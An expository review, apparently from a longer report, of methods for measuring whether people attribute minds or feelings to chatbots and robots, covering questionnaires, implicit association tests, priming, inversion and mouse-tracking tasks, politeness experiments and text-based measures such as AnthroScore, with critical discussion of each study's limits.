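Brief contact with a chatbot can raise people's ratings of how much of a mind it has. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2023), in *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, found an increase whose size depended on people's general tendency to anthropomorphise. Colombatto and colleagues cite evidence that reading as few as three answers is enough to raise ratings.

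In a later study, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants' ratings of their own capacities to act and feel also rose after they read a language model's responses. Participants may have compared themselves with the model, or used the scale differently the second time, and presumably had not learned from the responses that they could feel more than they had thought. To separate such effects from a change in beliefs about ChatGPT, a study would need a comparison group that reads something ordinary, such as an encyclopaedia entry, and answers the same questions twice.

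More dramatic contact with an AI has changed people's answers only modestly. Caviola describes an experiment in which he and Allen prompted GPT-4 to act as if it were sentient, then had people play an economic game with it. Participants could earn more money by "harming" it, and if they did, it described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, average ratings of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. Participants tended to regard the pleading as pretence.

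Descriptions can have a much larger effect. In one experiment, Pauketat and colleagues told some participants that a cool breeze had given Corion, an invented assistant, intense pleasure, and told others that Corion had felt nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated its sentience at 69 on average and the second group at 6. Much of this difference only shows that people remembered what they had just read.

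In another experiment, people inferred feelings from descriptions that mentioned only independence. One group read that Corion had turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The other group read that it could never turn itself on. The first group rated its sentience about 30 points higher. Describing Corion as sentient also raised ratings of its autonomy, by about 37 points. These comparisons were between extreme descriptions, so they don't show how much an ordinary user's rating would rise on learning that her chatbot can now book flights by itself.

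People may also resist the description of an AI that a questionnaire gives them. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants across five experiments imagined AI systems they could not distinguish from humans. On average, they still rated the systems about as low in consciousness as an ant. In one scenario, which Caviola describes, participants imagined an hour's video call in 2200 with a warm colleague called Emma. They then learned that she was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had feelings. Even so, 70% rated an ant higher than Emma.

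People may have judged Corion and Emma so differently because the researchers asked about them in different ways. Corion's feelings were facts in a story, whereas Emma's depended on what experts said, and participants rated whether she had "real" feelings on the same scale they used for an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. A person can accept that Corion feels pleasure in the story without thinking that any actual AI could.

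The wording of news articles seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about AI with or without phrases such as "how they think". These phrases made little or no difference to opinions on questions such as who is responsible when AI does harm and whether humans will lose control of it. But the researchers did not ask participants to rate the systems' mental capacities, so they could have missed a small effect on mind attribution.

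Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026), an earlier survey found that the same conversational feature made a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. For example, an emotional reply might strike one user as heartfelt and another as a trick. If these effects cancelled out, the average would not change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that emotional replies have no effect.

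### Ambiguous words

Many mental words have a technical or everyday use that doesn't imply a mind. People say that a laptop has memory and that a thermostat "knows" when to switch off. A user who rates ChatGPT's memory at 90 may be describing what it does, without expressing a view about its inner life.

"Sentience" causes a different problem, because people use the word to mean more than the capacity to feel. When Pauketat and colleagues asked 124 people to define it, they mentioned thinking, awareness and consciousness as well as feeling. Another 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with sentience, and placed free will, human-like intelligence and life among the highest. A respondent who says that a chatbot is not sentient might therefore mean only that it is not alive.

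Definitions help respondents understand the questions. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that subjective experience was "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view" and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. A researcher could also have people apply the definition to a dog and a thermostat before they consider a chatbot. People who say that a thermostat has subjective experience have probably misunderstood the definition, although a few may hold an unusual philosophical view.

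It also helps to ask about mental capacities and minds separately. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) distinguishes perceiving particular mental capacities in a robot from ascribing a mind to it. If the user with the spreadsheet rates ChatGPT highly for planning but says it has no mind, a follow-up question could establish whether she thinks planning requires one.

### Answers to please or to save face

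Respondents may guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The risk is greatest when people rate a chatbot, watch it do something touching, and then rate it again, because the purpose of the study is fairly obvious. Embarrassment about seeming gullible has the opposite effect, leading people to understate how much of a mind they think the chatbot has. The two biases could cancel out in an average but still make individual scores misleading, which is a serious problem when comparing each person's answers with their behaviour.

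Researchers can avoid revealing a survey's purpose by showing different versions to different people and comparing the groups. Pauketat and colleagues did this and also advertised their experiments only as a "Social Science Study", to avoid especially attracting people with strong opinions about AI. To reduce embarrassment, a survey could be anonymous and begin by saying that thoughtful people disagree about chatbots. It would have to mention both opinions, since reassuring only the believers would invite people to agree with them.

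A list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements are true of them, protects privacy better than a direct question but is much less precise. Suppose 1,000 people take part, half of them get a list that includes the belief that chatbots have feelings, and the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated share of people who hold that belief would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 points if all 1,000 were asked directly. An experiment of this size could detect that 25% of the public was hiding the belief, but could not detect 5%.

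### Opinions formed on the spot

People will usually mark a scale even if they have never thought about the question. In February 2026, about half of US adults did not use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Few of them probably have a settled view of what it is like to be one. When Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their forecasts about AI and subjective experience, the median was 52%, or roughly "somewhat confident".

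Many people say they are unsure when a survey lets them. Caviola reports that when he and Ladak asked whether AI could ever have feelings, 44% said it never could, 25% thought it possible and 31% were uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 100, the uncertain respondents would have had to choose a number, and any number above 1 would have counted them among those who "attribute some consciousness" to AI.

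A better questionnaire would therefore offer "I don't know" and "I haven't thought about it" as separate answers, and ask how sure respondents are. The researcher could repeat the question some weeks later. If the user with the spreadsheet answers 5 in March and 40 in April, with no change in how she uses ChatGPT, neither number reliably records a belief that her apology could contradict. Respondents could also read a short argument on each side before the second round. If their answers change, they did not hold their original opinions firmly, though they may have been sincere.

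### AI in general or the chatbot someone uses

Respondents picture different things when a questionnaire asks about "AI". When Pew Research Center asked US adults what technology they first associate with AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Others named images, search engines or the internet. Two people may therefore disagree about whether "AI" has feelings only because they are thinking of different technologies.

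Some questions are about AI systems that respondents could not have used. In *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), YouGov asked 3,516 US adults whether some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness". A user can think this almost certain and still be sure that the chatbot on her phone feels nothing. Even a question about the present can be too broad, because someone may suspect that a laboratory has an unreleased conscious system.

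In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked one question about "any robots/AIs that currently exist" and a more specific one about ChatGPT. Participants in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence* described something more specific still, a situation they had experienced themselves, such as one in which an artificial agent did something surprising. Some of the prompts were leading, since a person asked to recall a time when a machine seemed to be in pain will try to think of one. A neutral version would ask users to describe their latest conversation with ChatGPT, and then ask whether anything they typed could have hurt it.

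## How do timed tests measure the association between machines and minds?

Timed tests avoid some of the problems with questionnaires because people sort or recognise things instead of answering questions about minds. Psychologists have used several such tasks to study what people associate with robots, most often the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

### Seven blocks and one score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people associate a robot's eyes with feelings. A participant sorts robot pictures and words such as "sensitive" and "impassive" as fast as she can, pressing the E key for a category on the left of the screen and I for one on the right. The layout below is adapted from the one that *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used to compare robots with humans, with the categories changed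 to eyes and feeling.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | With eyes | Without eyes |
| 2 | 20 | Feeling | Unfeeling |
| 3 | 20 | With eyes, or feeling | Without eyes, or unfeeling |
| 4 | 40 | With eyes, or feeling | Without eyes, or unfeeling |
| 5 | 20 | Without eyes | With eyes |
| 6 | 20 | Without eyes, or feeling | With eyes, or unfeeling |
| 7 | 40 | Without eyes, or feeling | With eyes, or unfeeling |

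Blocks 1, 2 and 5 only teach her which key goes with which category. The researcher compares blocks 3 and 4 with blocks 6 and 7. In blocks 3 and 4, she presses the same key for a robot with eyes and for the word "sensitive". If she associates the two, she can treat them almost as a single category and should respond quickly. In blocks 6 and 7, the same robot shares a key with "impassive", so she has to keep the rule in mind and should slow down. The task takes about six minutes.

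People also tend to be slower at whichever pairing comes second, because they first have to unlearn the other one. Researchers therefore usually give half the participants the pairings in the opposite order. This balances the order effect in the group's average but does not correct any one person's score.

The usual score, called D, is the difference between her average response times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of all her responses in both. Say she averages 760 milliseconds when robots with eyes share a key with feeling words and 850 milliseconds when they share one with unfeeling words, and her responses have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. Then

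D = (850 − 760) / 300 = 0.30.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation stops slow people from getting large scores just for being slow. Someone who takes twice as long on every trial would average 1,520 and 1,700 milliseconds, a gap of 180 instead of 90. Their standard deviation would also double, to 600, so their D would still be 0.30.

D cannot go above 2 or below −2, because a gap between the pairings also adds to the standard deviation. If every response took 600 milliseconds in one pairing and 1,000 in the other, the gap would be 400, the standard deviation 200 and D 2. Real scores are much smaller. Diana and colleagues treat about 0.15 as a slight preference, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong. They also drop responses faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than 10 seconds, since these suggest someone pressed a key without looking or stopped paying attention.

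The score is relative, so a D of 0.30 does not mean that the participant thinks robots with eyes have feelings. She would get the same result if she had no particular association with robots that have eyes but found eyeless ones especially cold. The cut-offs are only conventions for describing the size of a score, and nobody has worked out how much belief, if any, corresponds to 0.35. One sitting also gives only a rough estimate of her score.

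### Robots with and without eyes

Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster used this kind of test in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026). According to Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, they began with a questionnaire. They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, showing each robot with and without eyes. Two hundred adults from Western, English-speaking countries each saw 24 pictures and rated every robot from 1 to 9 on four questions, such as whether it could feel fear or act with self-control. Participants rated robots with eyes higher for both experience and agency, and the difference was larger for robots that looked like children.

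Another 100 people took an IAT with five of the robots. For 51 of them, the words described high or low agency, such as "autonomous" and "planful" or "passive" and "mindless". The other 49 saw words for high or low experience, such as "emotional" and "sensitive" or "impassive" and "unfeeling". Both groups responded faster when robots with eyes shared a key with the words for high agency or high experience.

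The IAT and the ratings agree, although the two methods have different weaknesses. It is harder to fake a convincing pattern of response times than to give the ratings a researcher expects, so the IAT result makes it less likely that participants gave their ratings only to please the researcher.

But agreement between the averages of two groups does not show that the two measures agree about any individual. Suppose four people rate robots with eyes 1, 2, 3 and 4 points higher than robots without, and their D scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. On average, they favour robots with eyes on both measures, by 2.5 points on the questionnaire and by 0.25 on the IAT. Yet the people with stronger preferences on the questionnaire have weaker associations on the IAT, and the correlation between the measures is −1. Hietanen and colleagues could not have detected such a pattern, because different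 people took the questionnaire and the IAT.

To find people like the user who denies that ChatGPT has feelings and then apologises to it, a researcher needs both a timed test score and explicit ratings from each person. Even if the eye study had collected both from each person and they had matched perfectly, it would not have found a hidden belief, because people said openly that robots with eyes had more of a mind. People can also associate eyes with feeling while denying that any robot feels. Someone could rate robots with eyes 2 out of 9 for fear and the others 1, think that none of them really feels anything, and still sort faster when eyes are paired with feeling.

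Hietanen draws a stronger conclusion. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025) explains that the IAT did not rely on conscious self-assessment and takes the result to suggest that eyes increase mind perception at an "early, preconscious level". The IAT cannot establish this, because participants see each picture clearly, know which categories they are pairing, and often notice that one pairing is harder. To test for preconscious processing, the researchers could have shown pictures of the robots too briefly for anyone to notice whether they had eyes, and checked whether the eyes still made a difference.

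The earlier Mind Perception IAT, introduced in *Mind the Machines* (Li, Terfurth and colleagues, 2022), compares robots with people. Participants sort pictures of humans and humanoid robots together with words for high and low agency or high and low experience. *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a valuable method that could also use videos. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much feeling people attribute to robots. If people are faster when humans share a key with "high experience", they associate feeling more with humans than with robots, which almost anybody would say if asked. A person who thinks robots feel a little and a person who thinks they feel nothing could both produce that result.

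### Liking a robot and attributing a mind to it

Most IATs about robots measure whether people like robots. They use the categories "good" and "bad" instead of "feeling" and "unfeeling", so the score shows which target people find more pleasant. A person can like a robot vacuum cleaner without attributing feelings to it, and can dislike an android because it seems too much like a person.

Diana and colleagues gave 320 Dutch and Japanese participants two tests of liking, one comparing robots with humans and the other comparing computer-drawn avatars with humans. Average D scores were about 0.27 for robots and 0.31 for avatars, a modest preference for humans in both cases. Dutch and Japanese participants did not differ reliably, and whether the robots looked like people or machines made no consistent difference.

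Other researchers have used these tests to study what changes people's feelings about robots. Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021), in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, found that meeting a robot affected both what people said about robots and how they scored on an implicit measure. Yamaguchi's *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces* examined the "uncanny valley", the dislike people often feel for faces that are almost but not quite human. It used a single-category IAT, which has only one kind of target, so robots don't have to be compared with anything else. Other IATs cover AI in general, and these too measure liking.

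Liking can also distort a test of mind attribution. "Unfeeling" and "mindless" are unflattering words, so a participant who finds robots without eyes ugly may be quick to pair them with any unpleasant word, whatever she thinks about their minds. A researcher could check for this by giving the same people a second IAT with the same pictures and words such as "lovely" and "awful". If the preference for robots with eyes was just as strong there, and people who scored higher on one test also tended to score higher on the other, the first test would mostly have measured liking. The researcher could also use unpleasant words for feeling, such as "frightened" and "miserable", and pleasant words for its absence, such as "calm".

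### Priming

In a priming task, participants see one thing briefly and then respond to another. Reading "doctor" usually makes people quicker to recognise "nurse", presumably because thinking of one brings the other to mind. This effect is called semantic priming. To test whether people link robots with emotions, a researcher can show a picture of a robot, then a word such as "joy", and measure how fast participants recognise the word. If they recognise "joy" as quickly after a robot as after a human face, and more slowly after a toaster, that would suggest a link.

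Unlike the IAT, this task does not tell participants to put robots and emotions in the same category. They only respond to the word, and may not realise the researcher is interested in what came before it. *Ascribing emotions to robots* (Spatola and Wudarczyk, 2021) examined explicit and implicit attribution of emotions to robots, and how human-like people perceived the robots to be.

*Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* (Dacey and Coane, 2023) describes another priming study, in which participants first played a game with a robot called Robovie. They then saw a picture of Robovie or of a different robot and had to decide whether a black-and-white silhouette showed a human or an object. The study's researchers predicted that people who implicitly saw Robovie as human-like would recognise human silhouettes more easily after seeing its picture, and they found this priming effect.

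The researchers had also hoped to show that implicit and explicit anthropomorphism are separate processes. They tried to change what people said about Robovie by giving them reasons to think harder, and to change the priming effect by making Robovie act more or less emotionally during the game. If the processes were separate, each change should have affected only one measure, but the researchers did not find this pattern. The two processes may be closely connected, or the silhouettes may have been a poor measure of anthropomorphism. The researchers acknowledged that there was no established implicit measure to check theirs against.

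Dacey and Coane developed a measure based on affective priming, in which participants see a pleasant or unpleasant picture and then judge whether a word is positive or negative. Their participants saw an animal's face for half a second and then, a quarter of a second later, a word. Some of the faces looked happy to humans and others looked sad. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth looks as if it is smiling, for example, but the expression usually signals something closer to fear. If seeing the "smile" makes positive words easier to classify, people must be reading the chimpanzee's face as they would a person's.

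The faces affected how accurately people classified the words but not how fast. When the animal faces ranged from mammals to insects, only adults over 60 made fewer mistakes if the face matched the word. When the faces were all primates, younger adults showed the effect too. Human faces produced a similar pattern.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to anthropomorphise, but their answers were unrelated to the size of the priming effect in all the experiments. In the first experiment, younger adults even scored higher on the questionnaire but showed no priming effect. The lack of a relationship is not very surprising, because the questionnaire measures whether people think an animal has a mind at all, while the priming task measures which emotion they see in its face. A biologist who is sure that chimpanzees have feelings, and knows what bared teeth mean,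 could score high on the questionnaire and still be briefly misled by the grin. Each person in the first experiment also saw only three or four faces of each kind with each kind of word, which is too few to measure an individual well.

### Upside-down robots

People are bad at recognising upside-down faces. The usual explanation is that they recognise faces and bodies from how the parts fit together, which is hard to see upside down, but recognise a house from separate features such as its door. If turning a picture of a robot upside down makes the robot harder to recognise, people may be processing it more like a person than like an object.

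In *Human- or object-like?*, Sacino, Cocchella and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 302 Italian students. Participants saw a picture, either upright or inverted, for a quarter of a second. After a one-second pause, they saw the same picture next to its mirror image and had to choose the original. The researchers scored accuracy instead of speed, and measured the inversion effect as the difference in accuracy between upright and inverted pictures.

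| Picture | Correct when upright | Correct when inverted |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: bodies** | | |
| Humans | 82% | 73% |
| Robots | 83% | 75% |
| Shop mannequins | 85% | 74% |
| **Second experiment: bodies and buildings** | | |
| Humans | 87% | 81% |
| Very human-like robots | 89% | 81% |
| Less human-like robots | 88% | 83% |
| Buildings | 85% | 83% |
| **Third experiment: faces and tools** | | |
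| Humans | 86% | 77% |
| Very human-like robots | 85% | 79% |
| Less human-like robots | 76% | 75% |
| Household tools | 91% | 90% |

Robot bodies produced an inversion effect even when they did not look very human, but only the most human-like robot faces did. Sacino and colleagues call this "cognitive anthropomorphism" and argue that people can process robots as social agents instead of objects.

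The mannequin results are a problem for using this task to measure mind attribution. Turning the mannequins upside down reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points, more than it did for either robots or living people. Few people think that mannequins have thoughts, so the task probably detects a human shape. A human shape might still be one of the things that lead people to attribute a mind. But a chatbot has no body to turn upside down, and a person could in principle attribute rich feelings to a machine that looks nothing like a human without showing any inversion effect.

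### Hesitation

Mouse tracking is used to detect whether a person who clicks "no" was also drawn to "yes". The two answers appear in the top corners of the screen, and a computer records the cursor's path from the bottom. The path is nearly straight if the person is certain, but if the other answer attracts her, it may bend towards that answer before she corrects herself. Researchers measure either the path's greatest distance from a straight line or the area between the path and the line.

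Timed tests could be useful for studying users who deny that machines have feelings. Giebeler's *In the Face of Uncertainty* proposes having people judge whether 20 robots can act, plan, feel and sense while a computer tracks their cursor. Giebeler suggests that people may be reluctant to attribute feelings to robots partly because doing so seems to break a social norm, and predicts more uncertainty about feeling than about planning. Giebeler and Wiese's *Wall-E versus Terminator* proposes a related design in which participants see a word such as "love" or "reason" and choose which of two robots it fits better. Both papers describe planned studies and report no results.

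A bent path would be hard to interpret even if Giebeler's predictions were right. A user might drift towards "yes, it can feel" because part of her believes it, because she is unsure what "feel" means, or because she expects the researcher to want that answer. Asking about a dog and a toaster as well would help here too, because someone who wavers only over the robot is at least not confused by the word "feel".

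Mouse tracking has had mixed success in studies of robots so far. In *Torn Between Love and Hate*, Stapels and Eyssel (2024) used it to study mixed feelings about robots in four experiments with 411 people. Participants consistently reported more conflicting thoughts and feelings about robots than about things that most people simply like or dislike, and took longer to evaluate them. Their cursor paths did not consistently show this conflict. These experiments were also about liking, but they show that hesitation may appear in response times and in what people say but not in cursor paths.

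In *Mind Perception at Play*, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) had 160 people aged 18 to 73 watch live actors through a 55-inch screen that could turn transparent. The actor was either a woman or Pepper, a humanoid robot. For six seconds the actor waved, saluted, blew a kiss, played peek-a-boo, or mimed drinking, driving, jogging or shooting an arrow. Then the screen turned opaque and participants clicked "High" or "Low" to rate agency or, in other blocks, experience.

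People chose "High" for agency about as often for Pepper as for the woman, but less often for experience. They were slower to judge Pepper on both. Gestures aimed at the viewer, such as waving, led to more "High" answers for experience than actions such as jogging did. When people judged agency, these gestures did not reliably change their answers, but they responded more slowly and their cursor paths were more crooked. Among the 55 participants aged 18 to 35, Pepper got more "High" answers for agency than the woman did. The researchers suggest that these participants had expected little of the robot. Some said aloud that they were surprised it could do everything a human could.

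Pekçetin and colleagues call their procedure a Real-World Implicit Association Test, but it is a short questionnaire that also records how people reach their answers. The researchers teach participants what "agency" and "experience" mean, then ask a direct question about one of them. Participants are told to be quick but have up to 30 seconds, and they took about two seconds on average. Unlike the IAT above, the procedure has no switch between two pairings that share a key.

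According to Pekçetin and colleagues, participants had to decide whether what they saw required a high or low capacity. This question is also easy to misread as one about the robot's mind. Blowing a kiss normally requires affection, so someone might click "High Experience" for Pepper's kiss while thinking that Pepper felt nothing.

### Do the scores match what people say?

To find out whether a timed test and a questionnaire rank people in the same order, researchers have to give both to the same people. The available correlations between the two are low, and none of those below comes from an IAT about minds.

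| Study | Timed task | What the task concerns | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues, 158 Dutch participants | IAT, robots and humans | Liking | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Diana and colleagues, 162 Japanese participants | IAT, robots and humans | Liking | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| Sacino and colleagues, 302 participants | Inversion | Human shape | −0.18 to 0.04 |
| Dacey and Coane | Affective priming, animals | Apparent emotion | No relation found |

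Even the highest of these correlations, 0.31, is weak. It means that if two Dutch participants differ in how nervous they say they are about dealing with robots, the more nervous one will also have the stronger IAT preference for humans about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The Japanese result is harder to explain. Japanese participants preferred humans on the IAT about as much as Dutch participants did, but their questionnaire answers about robots did not predict their individual IAT scores. This difference in correlation between the two countries is hard to attribute to chance, although Diana and colleagues' analysis was exploratory and they had not predicted the difference. Perhaps Japanese participants answered the questionnaire with different robots in mind, or were more guarded. The two samples also came from different recruitment websites.

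The questionnaire did not correlate with the IAT about avatars in either country. A simple explanation is that the questionnaire was about robots, and a person may dread talking to a robot but not mind a cartoon face on a screen.

Earlier tests of liking also gave mixed results. Diana and colleagues cite one by Sanders and colleagues that found no correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes to robots. In another, by MacDorman and colleagues, Japanese participants reported warmer feelings towards robots than Americans did, yet both groups showed a similar preference for humans on an IAT.

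Sacino and colleagues found no relation between the inversion effect and how much of a mind people said robots had. In the first two experiments, answers averaged only about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most were near the minimum and differed little, which makes a correlation harder to find. This cannot fully explain the result, because answers varied widely on the 0 to 10 scale used in the third experiment and there was still no correlation. With around 100 people in each experiment, the researchers could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1 but probably not one of 0.4.

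Złotowski and Bartneck had found a positive relation in 2013. Sacino and colleagues point out that the earlier study included robots that did not look human, which may have produced a wider range of opinions. It also did not control for asymmetry in the pictures. A robot with one arm raised is easier to tell from its mirror image than a symmetrical one, so asymmetry can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to anthropomorphism.

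Sacino and colleagues also interpret their result as a sign that implicit measures capture mental processes that questionnaires miss. They may be right, but a low correlation is weak evidence for this. A task that measured only how alert people were would also be unrelated to their opinions about robots. The results for the mannequins suggest instead that the task and the questionnaire simply measured different things.

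Pekçetin and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke as showing that people tend to attribute more mental states to robots on non-verbal measures than on verbal ones. This would matter a great deal if it meant that people hide or overlook some of what they believe, but response times and ratings have no common unit. Without an independent way to relate the two scales, researchers can't say whether a D score of 0.30 shows stronger attribution than a rating of 2 out of 9.

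### What about chatbots?

No published timed test appears to measure whether people associate a language-model chatbot, such as ChatGPT, with thinking or feeling. The existing tests of mind attribution use robots, and nearly all depend on a face or a body, so their results may not carry over to a program that people know mainly through its text.

The IAT could be adapted to chatbots, since its targets can be words. Participants might sort the names of chatbots and search engines together with words for feeling and unfeeling. Researchers would have to choose the names carefully, because "Claude", for example, is also a man's name, and people might link it with feelings for reasons unrelated to AI. Pictures of chat windows would avoid this, but the text in them would have to be short enough to read at a glance. Priming might suit chatbots better. Participants could read "I'm so sorry to hear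 that", labelled as coming from a chatbot, a person or an automated phone line, and then respond to a word such as "caring".

The same users should also take a test of liking with the same names, and rate both chatbots and search engines on a questionnaire. The IAT score compares chatbots with search engines, so the researcher should compare it with the difference between the two ratings, not with the chatbot rating alone. Suppose a user rates chatbots 3 out of 100 for feeling and search engines 1, and sorts faster when chatbots are paired with feeling. Her low rating for chatbots might seem to contradict her IAT score, but both results put chatbots above search engines on feeling.

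Suppose a user gives both of them 1 and still gets a D of 0.5. She might have a hidden belief, but she might also have read a lot of news stories about people who fall in love with chatbots, which can make an idea more familiar without making it more convincing. The researcher could test this by recruiting people who often discuss whether chatbots have feelings and firmly reject the idea, such as sceptical AI researchers. If they too sorted faster when chatbots shared a key with feeling words, the score would probably reflect what people have heard about chatbots.

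## Can conduct, language or brain activity reveal an unspoken attribution?

A keyboard sorting task has little in common with the apology the user with the spreadsheet typed to ChatGPT. Other researchers have studied how people treat machines and talk about them, and a few have scanned people's brains.

### The computer that asked about itself

Students will probably rate a lesson more kindly if their own teacher asks than if a stranger does, and their answers will differ less from one another. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way.

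In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), 30 students each worked with a computer tutor. Each student read 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on the first date, and took a 12-question test. The program marked eight answers correct for everyone and displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students then rated the tutor on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. To avoid suggesting a person, the researchers gave the program no face or voice and used "this computer" instead of "I" in its messages.

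Students who stayed at the tutor's computer gave ratings that averaged 5.6 on an index of favourability, while those who moved to the other computer averaged 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. A second study, with 30 people and talking computers, gave the same result. Because the questions were the same wherever people answered them, the researchers concluded that people were being polite to the machine.

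Nass and Moon, two of the experiment's designers, explained such politeness as habit, so they did not think it showed that people believed the computer had feelings to hurt.

The politeness effect may also have been much smaller than it looked. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, leaving out the paper questionnaire, and both groups averaged 5.7. The gap between groups fell from about one and a half standard deviations in the original to close to zero, with a margin of error that excludes an effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

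Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes familiar. In the early 1990s people used computers mainly for typing and email, so a computer that praised its own teaching was strange. On this account, people may soon stop responding socially to chatbots too.

The replication did not test this explanation, because nobody in it used a new technology. It is also hard to say in advance which technologies count as new. Heyselaar treats a robot that asked for help in 2016 as novel but robots in 2021 as familiar, and counts a text chatbot as familiar by 2003, when probably few people had talked to one. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, reported that people were not polite towards small computers, which were still fairly new at the time. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social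 Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, looked for a similar effect with a robot and also found it less robust than earlier work had suggested. The original experiment had ten people in each group, so it may have overestimated a small effect or found one by chance, which would explain all these results at least as well.

Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the computers shared their data through the cloud. The scores are compatible with this, since 5.7 is closer to the original experiment's "polite" average than to its "honest" one. But the averages come from different countries and decades, so the comparison is weak evidence. According to the encyclopaedia article *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people who use cloud services judge the company that provides them instead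 of the machine in front of them.

ChatGPT users have no particular machine to be polite to, so a new version of the experiment could have some users rate ChatGPT's help when ChatGPT itself asks, and others when a rival company's chatbot asks, with a believable promise that neither company will see the answers. It should also include a human tutor, to show how polite users are to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they took to be human than one they took to be a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, likewise found that people behave differently when talking with computers than with people. Someone may therefore show a machine some courtesy without treating it as a person.

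### Pronouns, thanks and mental verbs

A user may call a chatbot "she", thank it, or write that it "wants" or "understands" something. Such words are easy to count but hard to interpret. A user may say "she" only because the chatbot has a female voice, as people do with a satnav. Users may thank a chatbot to get better answers, since Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* reports that polite prompts might lead a model to draw on more courteous and credible text. And "understands" may just follow the language of computing, where "natural language understanding" has been the ordinary name for a branch of the field for decades.

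Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a measure that does not depend on a list of telltale words. It estimates how far a sentence frames a thing as human. A program hides the word for the thing, and a language model trained to fill gaps in text calculates how well different pronouns would fit. Take the sentence "The chatbot got annoyed with me", with the first two words hidden. Suppose the model gives "he", "she" and other human pronouns a combined probability of 0.30, and "it" and other non-human pronouns 0.10. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

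A = ln(0.30 / 0.10) ≈ 1.1.

The model therefore assigns a human pronoun three times the probability of a non-human one. A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a longer text's score is the average over its sentences. In a random sample of sentences about algorithms, models and similar technology, mostly from research papers, the average was −3.28, which means a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one.

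To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that attributed feelings, thoughts or human-like action to the technology. The marked sentences were more likely than the rest to have above-average scores.

The measure can still be badly wrong about what a writer thinks, because the score depends on how a sentence is built and not on what it claims. One of the high-scoring examples that Cheng and colleagues print says that large language models don't actually think. One of the low-scoring examples is about AI models that can mimic human cognition. Cheng and colleagues define the score by how far a text may lead its *reader* to anthropomorphise, not by what its writer believes.

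Convention strongly influences the scores. News headlines about research score higher than the abstracts of research papers, probably because headline writers like a subject that does something. Even experts often use human framing. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found that, among abstracts that mentioned large language models, the share with at least one sentence scoring above 0 rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Some researchers may have come to see more of a mind in their models, but "the model struggles with long documents" is also a short and familiar way to say that its error rate goes up.

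AnthroScore also requires text *about* a machine. Users talking to a chatbot mostly call it "you" or don't refer to it, so the measure can't score a message like "sorry, that was unfair".

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of whether users treat the assistant as having a mind in their messages, as in "What do you think?" or "I haven't told anyone this". Two trained coders agreed closely about which messages did so, with a score of 0.90 where 1 is perfect agreement, but they compared only 30 messages, of which six or seven qualified. People can evidently agree about what a message expresses, but their agreement doesn't show that the writer believes it, since someone can write "I haven't told anyone this" in a diary without thinking the diary has a mind.

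The users in this study were language models playing people, so the results are at best hypotheses about real users. They do show how much the count can depend on a user's style. Describing a simulated user as outgoing and talkative raised the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by 12 percentage points. Requests for the assistant's view accounted for about half of that increase. Talkative people may just ask "What do you think?" more often, whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

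### An "implicit" measure with 1,101 people

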